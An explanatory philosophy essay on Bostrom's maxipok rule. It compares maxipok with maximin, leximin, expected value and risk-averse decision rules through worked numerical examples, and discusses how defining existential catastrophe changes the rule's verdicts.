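# Maxipok: Choosing the Lowest Probability of Existential Catastrophe When Worst Cases Tie

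## Worst-case rules, ties and the maxipok rule

Maxipok is a rule for choices that could affect humanity's survival or long-term prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002), and the name is short for "maximize the probability of an OK outcome." An OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, which is either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development.

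Maxipok is of most interest when no option is safe. For example, a new technology might destroy civilization, but forgoing it might leave civilization exposed to an older danger that only the technology could have averted. Many people would first compare such options by their worst possible outcomes, but this produces a tie if every option could end in existential catastrophe. Maxipok breaks the tie by choosing the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe. There are other ways to break it, and they do not all favor the same option.

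### Maximin and leximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example with two actions and two scenarios. The first action yields 7 or 6, depending on the scenario, and the second yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first action because its worst outcome, 6, is better than the second action's worst outcome, 5.

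That calculation uses no probabilities. Maximin does not even need numbers, only a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best. Decision theorists speak of "risk" when a chooser knows the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them, and of "uncertainty" when the chooser knows the outcomes but has partial probabilities or none. Maximin is a natural proposal for choices under uncertainty, so several writers have used it to make the precautionary principle ("better safe than sorry") precise enough to apply.

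As a general rule it is hard to defend. Suppose the first scenario in the example has a probability of 0.99. A follower of maximin still turns down a nearly certain 15 for a nearly certain 7, all to avoid a one-in-a-hundred chance of ending up a single point worse off. Defenders of maximin have therefore tried to fence it in. Stephen Gardiner, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, adapted four conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. The chooser has no probabilities, or only very insecure ones. The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes. And the threats are realistic. Together these conditions presuppose that the guaranteed minimum is itself something the chooser can live with. (Economists also use "maximin" for a principle of Rawls's about justice, which favors the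 arrangement that is best for the worst-off class of people. That is a separate idea.)

Assume for now that all existential catastrophes are equally bad. If the worst case of every option is such a catastrophe, then every option has the same minimum, and maximin ranks them all equally. The tie holds even if one option has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and another has a 90% chance. It also holds when one option is never worse than another and sometimes much better, for example when both yield 0 in the first scenario, but one yields 100 in the second and the other yields 5.

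Under Gardiner's conditions, a chooser in this position should not use maximin, because the conditions require an option whose worst case is acceptable, and here there is none. The chooser still has to pick an option, whether the tie is read as a gap that a second rule should fill or as a sign that the chooser has applied a rule meant to secure safety where no option is safe.

Under leximin, short for "lexicographic maximin", a chooser whose options tie on their worst outcomes compares the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on until a difference appears. For example, suppose one option could yield 0, 4 or 9 and another 0, 6 or 7. The worst outcomes tie at 0, so the chooser compares the second-worst outcomes, 4 and 6, and selects the second option without comparing 9 with 7.

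In *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, the economist Maskin (1979) defined leximin precisely for choices without probabilities. One option defeats another if their outcomes can be lined up so that the first is better at some position and at least as good at every position below it. The scenarios can be relabeled in any way, so only an outcome's rank matters, not the scenario in which it occurs. Maskin derived the rule from conditions that include admissibility, the requirement to reject any option that is nowhere better than some rival and somewhere worse. Leximin therefore handles the 5-and-100 case correctly, where maximin ties. But it still ignores probabilities, so a second-worst outcome counts just as much if it is a remote possibility as if it is nearly certain.

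### Expected value, tie-breakers and lexical priority

The standard rule for choices with known probabilities is to maximize expected value. The expected value of an option is the average value of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EV(option) = Σ Pr(outcome | option) × value(outcome)

A fair coin that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 5. Calculating this requires numbers whose differences are meaningful, not just a ranking of outcomes, so that a chooser can tell whether moving from 0 to 60 is a bigger improvement than moving from 60 to 100.

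A tie-breaker is a second rule that a chooser uses only when a first rule ranks the options equal. For example, a football league might rank teams by points and use goal difference only to separate teams level on points. Even a much larger goal difference cannot lift a team above a rival with one more point.

That last feature is an instance of lexical priority. One consideration has lexical priority over another if the smallest difference in the first outweighs any difference in the second. Dictionaries order words in this way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. The philosopher Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, credits the term to Rawls and gives the example that, on some views, it is wrong to take one innocent life to spare any number of people a mild headache.

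Lexical priority is easy to state when outcomes are certain but awkward to apply when they are uncertain. One way to give life this priority within expected value theory is to treat a death as infinitely bad. Smith describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Each of three medicines would cure the disease but might cause a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If death is infinitely bad, the medicines tie, because an infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, which gives each medicine an expected value of minus infinity. They also tie under maximin, because the worst case for each is the patient's death.

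Smith thinks the doctor clearly must give the third medicine, and it is hard to imagine anyone disagreeing. The case shows the appeal of breaking such ties by the probability of the worst outcome. But it is an easy case, because a patient who survives the first medicine is exactly as well off as one who survives the third. The more dangerous drugs have no advantage, so maximizing expected value with any finite penalty for death gives the same answer as minimizing the chance of killing the patient. The choice is harder when the option with the higher chance of catastrophe also leaves survivors better off.

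### What Bostrom proposed

In section 9.6 of the 2002 paper, Bostrom gave the rule as "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome" and defined an okay outcome as "any outcome that avoids existential disaster". He repeated the sentence in section 1.4 of *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013), changing only "okay outcome" to "OK outcome" and "existential disaster" to "existential catastrophe".

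Both papers describe maxipok as at best a "rule of thumb", a suggestion that holds until something overrides it. Bostrom denied that it is a principle of absolute validity, since there are clearly moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. He thought it was useful for setting priorities. He worried that people with a general wish to do good spend too much of their limited money and effort on projects that mainly make them feel good.

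The rule is also narrow in scope. In 2013 Bostrom offered it for "impersonal moral action", meaning action out of concern for humankind as a whole, and not as a guide to what people owe their children or how a court should treat a defendant. He argued that existential catastrophe involves such an enormous loss of expected value that reducing its probability should dominate the other aims of someone acting from that concern.

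In 2002 he also described maxipok as a kind of "satisficing" rule, a phrase that does not appear in the 2013 statement. Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough rather than seeking the best one. The description fits in that maxipok sorts outcomes into acceptable and catastrophic and ignores any differences in value among the acceptable ones. But the rule also requires the chooser to maximize the probability of an acceptable outcome, however high that probability already is.

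*Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper published by Forethought in 2026, criticizes maxipok, which it restates as a rule for anyone "pursuing the impartial good". It attributes to Bostrom the view that reducing existential risk should be the sole priority of altruists who give equal weight to all times. A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to calling maxipok "false". The commenter wrote that a heuristic never gives the right answer every time, and that the fair test is how often it does well compared with the other heuristics people might have adopted.

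The commenter is right about Bostrom's wording in the passage that introduces the rule. But near the end of the 2013 paper, Bostrom went further, writing that, given certain assumptions, the problem of deciding rightly reduces to following maxipok, so critics who treat the rule as a claim about right action have some textual support.

Someone who uses maxipok as a tie-breaker after maximin compares worst cases first, and compares the probabilities of existential catastrophe only if the worst cases tie. Bostrom did not use maxipok this way. He presented it as an alternative to maximin, which he rejected because no available act removes existential risk entirely.

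This two-stage procedure never reverses a verdict of maxipok and only adds some verdicts among options that carry no existential risk, still assuming that all existential catastrophes are equally bad and worse than any acceptable outcome. If two options can both end in catastrophe, maximin ranks them equally and maxipok settles the choice. If only one of them can, both rules favor the safe one. If neither can, both options are certain to lead to an acceptable outcome, so maxipok ranks them equally, but maximin may still separate them by their worst cases.

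Bostrom's argument for maxipok doesn't easily justify using it to break ties under maximin. He addressed altruists deciding where their help would do the most good, and he argued from the size of the expected loss. The person who needs a tie-breaker might be a regulator who adopted maximin out of caution and then found that every option was unsafe. Someone persuaded by expected losses would have had little reason to adopt maximin, so the regulator needs a separate reason to break the tie by survival probability rather than by expected value or the second-worst outcome. Maxipok's standing as a respectable rule of thumb doesn't help much, because a tie-breaker has to settle the particular case in which maximin gave no answer, and a good average record is only part of what the regulator wants to know. The regulator must also now estimate probabilities, which maximin had made unnecessary.

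### Two options compared

An example with invented numbers shows the disagreement. There are three possible outcomes: an existential catastrophe worth 0, a mediocre future worth 60 and an excellent future worth 100. The mediocre future falls well short of what was possible, but not drastically enough to be a catastrophe, so it counts as acceptable. The chooser must pick option A or option B.

| Outcome | Value | Probability under A | Probability under B |
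|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Mediocre future | 60 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Excellent future | 100 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Maximin ties, since the worst case of each option is worth 0.

Considering the best case as well as the worst does not break the tie between A and B. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, a post on the M-Phi blog, explains the economist Leonid Hurwicz's 1951 proposal that a chooser without probabilities should score each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. If the best case has weight α and the worst case has weight 1 − α, A and B both score 100α, whatever α is. Any rule that depends only on the best and worst outcomes will produce a tie here, because A and B share both.

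Maxipok selects B because B's survival probability is 0.92 and A's is 0.90. The rule uses no other information, so it would select B by the same margin if the mediocre future were worth 1 instead of 60.

Expected value favors A:

EV(A) = 0.10 × 0 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.70 × 100 = 82

EV(B) = 0.08 × 0 + 0.52 × 60 + 0.40 × 100 = 71.2

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses P for the survival probability and K for the conditional value, meaning the expected value of the future given that no existential catastrophe occurs. When catastrophe is worth 0, expected value is P × K. For option A, P is 0.90 and K is about 91.1. For option B, P is 0.92 and K is about 77.4. Maxipok compares the options on P alone, so it favors B, whose P is slightly higher. Expected value favors A, because A's higher K more than makes up for its lower P.

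In the table, choosing B instead of A lowers the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points and the probability of an excellent future by thirty, and raises the probability of a mediocre future by thirty-two.

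## How maxipok and leximin break the same tie

Maxipok and leximin can both choose between options whose worst cases tie, but they use different information. Leximin requires a list of the possible scenarios, or "states", and a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best, but no probabilities. To apply maxipok, a chooser draws a line between catastrophic and acceptable outcomes and estimates the probability that each option leads to catastrophe, without ranking the outcomes within either class.

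### The two procedures

*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) describes a way to apply leximin that is easier to compare with maxipok. It gives the same result as sorting each option's outcomes and comparing the lists. The chooser counts the states in which each option yields the lowest value, and prefers the option with the smaller count. If the counts match, the chooser moves to the next-lowest value, and so on until the counts differ. In one of the paper's examples, which has four states, the first option yields 30, 60, 10 and 50, and the second yields 30, 10, 70 and 10. Maximin ranks the options equally because the worst outcome of each is 10. Leximin selects the first option because it yields 10 in only one state, while the second does so in two.

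Maxipok compares the options only once. For each option, the chooser adds up the probabilities of the states in which it leads to an acceptable outcome, then selects the option with the largest total. If the totals are equal, the procedure stops.

Both rules therefore start with the states in which an option leads to the worst outcome. Leximin counts those states, while maxipok adds up their probabilities.

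### Three unequal states

The two measures can rank options differently when the states are not equally likely. In the following example, 0 represents an existential catastrophe and 60 a mediocre but acceptable future.

| State | Probability | Option C | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 60 | 0 |

C and D tie under maximin because the worst outcome of each is 0. Sorted from worst to best, the outcomes are 0, 0, 60 for C and 0, 60, 60 for D. Leximin selects D because its second-worst outcome is 60 and C's is 0, although D is 90% likely to end in catastrophe. Maxipok selects C, whose survival probability is 0.90, compared with 0.10 for D. Expected value also favors C, by 54 to 6.

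D seems hard to defend for anyone who trusts these probabilities. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. C dominates D because C has a 90% chance of yielding 60 and D has only a 10% chance. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) cites an argument by Tarsney that respect for stochastic dominance might be the only property that all reasonable decision theories share.

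Leximin does no better with Smith's three medicines, which differ greatly in their chances of killing the patient. Each medicine may or may not cause a fatal reaction, so there are eight combinations of reactions. If the doctor treats each combination as a state, every medicine kills the patient in four of the eight. Leximin therefore ranks the medicines equally and allows the doctor to give any of them, including the most dangerous.

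A defender of leximin can reply that the rule is for people who have no probabilities, which is the setting in which Maskin derived it. If someone knows only that there are three possible states, and that C ends in catastrophe in two of them and D in one, choosing D looks sensible. But the verdict then depends entirely on how the chooser divided the possibilities into states.

### Dividing the states differently

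Suppose the chooser splits state 3 in two by whether an irrelevant coin lands heads. C now yields 0, 0, 60, 60 and D yields 60, 60, 0, 0. Each option has two catastrophic states, so leximin ranks them equally. If the chooser uses two coins and splits state 3 in four, D has four catastrophic states and C has two, so leximin selects C, even though nothing about the options has changed. Maxipok selects C throughout, because the probabilities of the pieces of state 3 still add up to 0.90.

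Gustafsson (2022) notes in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that leximin violates "state-individuation invariance", the requirement that splitting a state into duplicates should not affect the ranking of options. Maskin thought this requirement captured complete ignorance better than any other condition. Maximin satisfies it, but leximin satisfies only a weaker version, which applies when no outcome of one option is equal in value to an outcome of another. The weaker version therefore doesn't apply when worst cases tie, which is exactly when someone would want leximin as a tie-breaker.

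Maskin reports a theorem of Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz that makes it difficult for another rule without probabilities to break the tie and also ignore duplicate states. If a rule ranks options consistently, never ranks an option below another that does no better in any state, and ignores both the labels of states and any duplicates, it can depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) identifies the most discriminating rule of this kind that never contradicts maximin, which is to compare the worst outcomes and then, if those tie, the best. This rule doesn't break the tie between C and D, which both have a best outcome of 60 and a worst of 0, or between the earlier options A and B, which both have a best of 100 and a worst of 0.

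Blume and colleagues describe another candidate, the "protective criterion". The chooser sets aside the states in which two options yield the same value and compares the worst outcomes in the remaining states. C and D differ in every state, so no states are set aside and the tie remains. Gustafsson also points out that the criterion can violate transitivity.

Gustafsson proves that any rule for choosing without probabilities must be sensitive to how states are divided if it meets a few other plausible conditions, so he doesn't conclude that leximin is especially bad. His proof starts with two states and two options, one yielding 2 and 1 and the other 1 and 2. By symmetry, the options are equally good. Splitting the second state in two makes them yield 2, 1, 1 and 1, 2, 2. If splitting makes no difference, they are still equally good. By symmetry, 1, 2, 2 is also as good as 2, 2, 1. So 2,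 1, 1 is as good as 2, 2, 1, which is absurd, because 2, 2, 1 is better in one state and never worse.

Someone choosing between A and B, or between C and D, therefore has to count states, use probabilities or give up one of the other conditions. Maxipok avoids this problem only because its followers have already supplied the probabilities, which may be hard to obtain.

### Fifty equal states

When states are equally likely, counting them is equivalent to adding up their probabilities. For example, every probability in the earlier table of options A and B is a multiple of 0.02, so the chooser can divide the possibilities into 50 states with a probability of 0.02 each.

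| Outcome | Value | States under A | States under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Mediocre future | 60 | 10 | 26 |
| Excellent future | 100 | 35 | 20 |

Both sorted lists begin with four zeros. In the fifth position, A has another 0 and B has 60, so leximin selects B, as maxipok does. A's fifteen extra excellent futures don't affect leximin's choice, because the comparison ends before it reaches them.

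If there are N equally likely states, an option with survival probability P has N × (1 − P) catastrophic states, so the option with fewer of them has the higher P. As long as all catastrophes have the same value and every acceptable outcome is better, leximin first compares options by their number of catastrophic states, which is equivalent to maxipok's only comparison.

Maxipok and leximin can still differ when the survival probabilities are equal. Suppose a further option, E, has four catastrophic states, 10 mediocre ones and 36 excellent ones. Maxipok ranks E and B equally because both have a survival probability of 0.92. Leximin then compares the mediocre states and selects E, which has 10 to B's 26.

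The agreement about A and B also depends on dividing the possibilities into equally probable states. Suppose A's catastrophe has one possible cause, with probability 0.10, and B's has two other possible causes, each with probability 0.04. A chooser might naturally list one state for each cause. A would then have one catastrophic state and B would have two, so leximin would select A.

### The limit of extreme risk aversion

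Expected value involves no aversion to risk. Economists often add some by replacing each value x with a utility that rises more and more slowly as x increases, such as

u(x) = −exp(−λx)

where λ is a positive number. A larger λ means more aversion to risk. If an option yields the values x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, its expected utility is

EU = −(p₁ exp(−λx₁) + p₂ exp(−λx₂) + p₃ exp(−λx₃) + …)

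Number the values from worst to best, including every value that either of two options could yield (an option that cannot yield a value gives it a probability of zero). The better option is the one with the smaller sum in the brackets. Multiplying both options' sums by exp(λx₁) doesn't alter the ranking, and turns each sum into

p₁ + p₂ exp(−λ(x₂ − x₁)) + p₃ exp(−λ(x₃ − x₁)) + …

As λ grows, every term after the first shrinks toward zero. If the options differ in p₁, the chooser picks the one with the smaller p₁ once λ is large enough. If they have the same p₁, that term cancels and the same reasoning applies to x₂. In the limit, the chooser follows leximin with probabilities in place of counts, minimizing the probability of the worst outcome, then the probability of the next worst, and so on.

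For A and B, the switch comes well before the limit. B has the higher expected utility when

0.02 − 0.32 exp(−60λ) + 0.30 exp(−100λ) > 0

which is true for λ above about 0.043. At that level of risk aversion, a chooser would exchange a coin toss between 0 and 100 for a certain 16. That is very cautious, though far from infinitely so. Between C and D, the chooser prefers C at every positive λ, so even extreme risk aversion gives no support to leximin's verdict in the three-state case.

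If every state has the same weight, the limit is ordinary leximin. *Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) proves that the list of numbers with the smallest sum of exp(−cx) over its components x approaches the leximin choice as c grows, provided that the set of available lists is well behaved, as is the set of all mixtures of finitely many lists. The paper also constructs a set for which the method fails however large c becomes. Even where the method works, only the two smallest components are sure to approach their leximin values quickly, and the others can do so much more slowly.

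Maxipok matches the first step of the limit when all catastrophes are treated as equally bad. If some are worse than others, an extremely risk-averse chooser first minimizes the probability of the worst one, while a follower of maxipok minimizes their combined probability.

Caution about the worst outcome explains why someone might take the first step, but not why they should stop there. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, examines a precautionary principle formulated by Peterson that has the same form as maxipok. Under this principle, the chooser should prefer the act less likely to lead to a fatal outcome, and be indifferent if both acts are equally likely to do so. Stewart shows that the principle conflicts with the idea that, other things being equal, an option is better if a bad outcome is less likely.

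The same conflict arises if we leave B's catastrophes unchanged and swap the probabilities of its other two outcomes, so that the excellent future has a probability of 0.52 and the mediocre future 0.40. The new version is plainly better, yet the principle requires indifference between the two. The conflict comes from the second half of the principle, which requires indifference whenever survival probabilities are equal. Stewart allows that a defender of precaution may not want that half. Such a defender could say that equal survival probabilities leave the choice open and that other considerations may settle it.

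Another form of extreme risk aversion does not settle the choice between A and B. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility keeps the values of outcomes fixed and changes how much weight each part of an option's range gets, for example by weighting the worse parts more. Easwaran extends the theory so that the worst outcome can have infinite weight. He compares options in pairs, because an infinite weight can leave an option without a finite score. His rule still puts the worst outcome first, but it satisfies more of Buchak's axioms than maximin or leximin does.

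To apply this to A and B, we arrange each option's outcomes from best to worst on a scale from 0 to 1, giving each outcome a length equal to its probability. Between 0.40 and 0.70, A yields an excellent future and B a mediocre one, so A is ahead by 40 points. Between 0.90 and 0.92, only A is catastrophic, so B is ahead by 60 points. The options are equal everywhere else, including at the worst end, where the weight becomes infinite. The comparison therefore depends on the finite weights of the two stretches where they differ.

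Easwaran lists several functions R(w) that could set the weights. With R(w) = −log(1 − w), the weights are about 0.69 and 0.22, so A's advantage is worth 27.7 and B's 13.4, and the chooser selects A. With R(w) = tan(πw/2), the weights are about 1.24 and 1.60, so A's advantage is worth 49.4 and B's 96.1, and the chooser selects B. Both functions give infinite weight to the worst outcome. Someone who wants to justify maxipok as the natural choice of an extremely cautious person would have to explain why caution should take the first form rather than the second.

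### Partying before extinction

Bostrom rejected maximin because humanity cannot eliminate existential risk completely. His example is a "vacuum phase transition", a change in the state of empty space that might have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach Earth and destroy it at any moment. Every act therefore has extinction as its worst case. A follower of maximin should then choose the act with the greatest benefits assuming that extinction is imminent, so everyone should start partying. Bostrom joked in 2002 that this was an attractive option, and in 2013 he called the implication "implausible".

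Suppose, using invented numbers, that partying yields 1 if extinction comes soon and 50 if humanity survives, while working to reduce existential risk yields 0 and 100. Maximin selects partying because its worst outcome is 1 rather than 0, even if the work would raise the probability of survival from 0.50 to 0.99.

Bostrom's argument assumes that extinction after a party is better than extinction after a day's work. That seems right, but it means that the worst cases of the two acts don't tie. Maximin then recommends the party, which is a bad answer, but it needs no tie-breaker to reach it. If the chooser instead treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad, the worst cases tie and maximin no longer recommends the party. A person who uses maxipok to break ties under maximin has to treat catastrophes as equally bad, and so cannot also use Bostrom's argument to reject maximin.

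Under maximin, any difference in the worst case is decisive, however small. The worst cases tie only if the catastrophes are exactly equal in value or the chooser decides to round off their values. Without rounding, even a last party would prevent a tie, though it makes very little difference compared with the loss of the whole future.

The argument also needs extinction to come late enough for people to enjoy the party first. The vacuum transition could happen immediately, and then partying and working would have the same outcome. If that is the worst case, the two tie under maximin even when catastrophes differ in value. Leximin favors partying again, because the next-worst case might be extinction in an hour, and an hour of partying is better than an hour of work. (If some futures are worse than extinction, extinction is not the worst case.) Maxipok never favors partying on these grounds,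 since what people enjoy before a catastrophe does not affect the probability of avoiding one.

### Why the maximin step is idle

Applying maximin before maxipok adds verdicts only among options that carry no existential risk. If the chooser also treats all acceptable outcomes as equally good, so that every outcome is simply catastrophic or acceptable, applying maximin and then maxipok gives the same result as applying maxipok alone. Maximin still favors a safe option over a dangerous one, but so does maxipok, because the safe option has a catastrophe probability of zero.

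The one technical exception arises in some models with infinitely many states, where an outcome can be possible but have a probability of zero, like a dart landing on a particular point of a board. Maximin would count such a catastrophe against an option, but maxipok would not. This is unlikely to matter to a regulator, who will be working with a short list of scenarios.

If the chooser still ranks acceptable outcomes by how good they are, the maximin step has some effect, but an odd one. Given a choice between a guaranteed excellent future and a guaranteed mediocre one, the chooser picks the excellent future because its worst case is better. But if both options carry the same 10% chance of catastrophe, their worst cases tie and their survival probabilities are both 0.90. The chooser is then indifferent between a 90% chance of an excellent future and a 90% chance of a mediocre one.

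This violates independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory, which says that mixing two options with the same chance of the same third outcome should not change which is better. In *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, Lehmann discusses a nearly identical rule, which compares the worst outcomes and, if they are the same, their probabilities. He notes that it violates both independence and continuity. Continuity implies that if an excellent future is better than a mediocre one, some sufficiently small risk of catastrophe is worth taking to replace a certain mediocre future with a nearly certain excellent one. The two-stage procedure never permits that exchange.

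Lehmann thinks such preferences can be rational. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket hoping to win a vacation in Hawaii may not care whether the losers receive a free magazine. But the difference between an excellent future and a mediocre one matters far more than a magazine, and someone who cares about that difference when there is no danger has no obvious reason to stop caring when both options are equally dangerous.

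Maxipok alone doesn't violate either axiom. It is the same as maximizing expected value when every acceptable outcome is worth 1 and every catastrophe is worth 0. Someone who follows it is indifferent between excellent and mediocre futures from the start, which is consistent but hard to accept.

Blume and colleagues describe a better rule, taken from the economist John Chipman, for someone who wants to keep the difference. An investor first minimizes the probability of ruin and then maximizes expected wealth among the options that tie. The rule satisfies independence and violates only continuity. Applied to existential risk, it would use maxipok first and expected value to break ties. It would still rank B above A, but it would also rank the excellent future above the mediocre one whenever the two carried the same risk.

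## Which outcomes count as catastrophe, and whether all count alike

Most examples so far treated all catastrophes alike and took the line between catastrophic and acceptable outcomes as given. Philosophers draw this line in different places, and moving it can change which option the rule selects.

### The four classes

In 2013 Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes by whether humanity ever reaches "technological maturity", a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. He uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, so descendants who no longer belonged to our species would still count.

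| Class | What happens | Needs a value judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | No |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | No |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that allows only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can put it right | Yes |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | Yes |

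Stagnation could mean a collapse without recovery, an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, or a plateau far below technological maturity. A plateau could result if a stable world regime blocked new technology or if a pause on one technology became permanent. As an example of flawed realization, Bostrom imagines machines without consciousness replacing biological minds, which might leave a rich and capable civilization with nobody to enjoy it.

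The two classes that need no value judgment include some odd outcomes. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that would be fairly benign under some theories of value, and he denies that badness is part of the definition. A peaceful, happy society that never came near technological maturity would also count, because it would have stagnated. Someone who applies maxipok with these classes might therefore be minimizing the probability of something they don't think is bad.

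Bostrom treats stagnation so severely because it would forgo most of the value humanity could realize. He assumes that the value of lives adds up, regardless of where or when people live. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, there would be at least 10¹⁶ more lives, or about 10¹⁸ years of life if each lasted a century. His lower bound for biological human life in the accessible universe is 10³⁴ years. On these figures, a contented Earth that lasted a billion years would realize about one part in 10¹⁶ of humanity's potential. That is a drastic loss by this measure, although most people who hear the phrase "OK outcome" would probably consider such an Earth a triumph.

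### Value, expected value or potential

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition of existential catastrophe to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, regards this as essentially equivalent to Bostrom's version. Ord had no need to mention extinction, since it destroys that potential anyway, and he too means a permanent loss. He has also said that "humanity" is not supposed to exclude the value of the environment or other animals, a remark quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity*.

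A definition in terms of extinction alone would be easier to apply, but Greaves thinks it leaves out too much. A nuclear war might reduce the survivors to subsistence for good, or a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world. Either might be about as bad as extinction.

The word "potential" is ambiguous. It might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves tests this reading on a world dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as before, so the takeover has destroyed no potential, yet the concept of existential catastrophe should clearly cover it. Potential might instead mean how well things would be expected to go if humanity acted as well as it could. That reading fails because many of the scenarios people worry about, including lasting dictatorship, are catastrophes because humanity would not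 act well in them.

She concludes that a loss of potential is best understood as a loss of expected value. An event is then an existential catastrophe if

E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinct)]

where E(before) is the expected value of the future before taking the event into account, E(after) is its expected value given the event, and E(extinct) is its expected value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The fraction α is large but vague. Greaves suggests 90% and says that 50% would also be reasonable.

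"Given the event" could cover what an event reveals as well as what it causes. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow, and people later find proof. The proof makes the future look much worse, but the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship secured its power. To avoid counting the discovery as a second catastrophe, Greaves prefers to consider only what the event would cause.

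Greaves also considers defining catastrophes by their actual effects, so that a takeover is a catastrophe only if the loss actually follows. On this definition, helping a stranger across the road could turn out to be an existential catastrophe if it unforeseeably led to a dictatorship a century later. She finds this a little strange but perhaps harmless.

The choice between these definitions can change which option maxipok selects. Suppose the first option has a 10% chance of leading to a world dictatorship, and the second has an 8% chance of causing extinction. The dictatorship has a 40% chance of being overthrown with nothing lost, and otherwise makes the future worthless. A takeover would destroy 60% of the future's expected value, so with α at 50% it counts as a catastrophe even if the dictatorship is later overthrown. The probabilities of catastrophe are then 10% and 8%, and maxipok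 selects the second option. If only a lasting dictatorship counts as a catastrophe, the probabilities are 6% and 8%, and maxipok selects the first.

The second way of counting seems better here, since a temporary dictatorship that does no lasting damage is hardly comparable to extinction. It also fits the word "permanent" in Bostrom's definition. But anyone who follows Greaves in calling the dictatorship's overthrow an "existential eucatastrophe", a gain as large as a catastrophe's loss, has to say that the catastrophe did occur. A history in which humanity fully recovers from an existential catastrophe then does not literally count as an outcome that "avoids existential catastrophe".

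### Moving the line between A and B

Maxipok selected B over A in the earlier example because the mediocre future, worth 60, counted as acceptable. If it counts as a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe rises from 0.10 to 0.30 for A and from 0.08 to 0.60 for B, so maxipok selects A. The expected values stay the same because they don't depend on which outcomes count as catastrophes.

A defender of maxipok can fairly say that a future worth 60% of the best one is not a catastrophe on any definition discussed here. Bostrom reserves "flawed realization" for futures that achieve a small part of what was possible. But this defence depends on the 60% figure. If the mediocre future is worth 20, the expected values of A and B fall to 74 and 50.4, and ending up with 20 means losing 73% of the expected value under A or 60% under B. Both losses are catastrophes if α is 50%, and neither is if α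 is 90%. Greaves considers both thresholds reasonable, yet maxipok selects A at one and B at the other.

The reversal is possible because neither option stochastically dominates the other. Wherever the chooser draws the line, maxipok picks the option more likely to reach it. A dominant option is always at least as likely to reach the line. Without dominance, each option is more likely to reach the line at some placements, so moving the line can reverse the choice. The choice between options C and D cannot reverse, because C dominates D.

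Moral uncertainty makes the rule still more sensitive. Bostrom argues that a situation carries existential risk if we know what will happen but reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, even if it later turns out to be fine. One way to quantify this is to let q be the chooser's confidence that the mediocre future is a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.10 + 0.20q under A and 0.08 + 0.52q under B. These are equal when q is 0.0625, so a chooser who is 94% sure that the mediocre future is acceptable selects B, and one who is 93% sure selects A.

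The choice between A and B therefore depends heavily on a vague boundary. A regulator making that choice would notice the problem, but people who use maxipok to set broad priorities may never notice it, because reducing the risk of extinction usually looks good wherever the line falls. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, a forum post, argues that assumptions which began as rules of thumb have become fixed in terms such as "existential catastrophe" and now steer people away from expected value. The A and B example partly supports this argument, because a yes-or-no term discards the difference between 20 and 60, or between 60 and 100, before anyone has compared the options.

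Another complication is that Greaves's definition measures loss against what people expected. Suppose the only possible futures are worth 20 and 100, and people learn that theirs will be worth 20. If the better future had a 90% chance, the expected value was 92 and the loss is 78%. If it had only a 5% chance, the expected value was 24 and the loss is 17%. Greaves accepts this on the grounds that an event that was almost certain anyway is close to being the status quo. As a guide to choice, though, it seems backwards, because the same future becomes acceptable once people no longer expect a better one. Someone using maxipok would do better to measure every option's outcomes from one fixed baseline.

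### How long survival has to last

Nothing survives forever, so an outcome cannot be acceptable only if humanity never dies out. If the risk of extinction is h every year, the probability of surviving for t years is

P(t) = (1 − h)ᵗ

If the annual risk h is one in a thousand, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 0.01% chance of lasting ten thousand. Cutting h to one in ten thousand makes these periods ten times longer, but P(t) still tends to zero. Any two options with constant positive risks therefore have the same long-run survival probability, zero, and a rule meant to break ties would be unable to choose between them on that basis.

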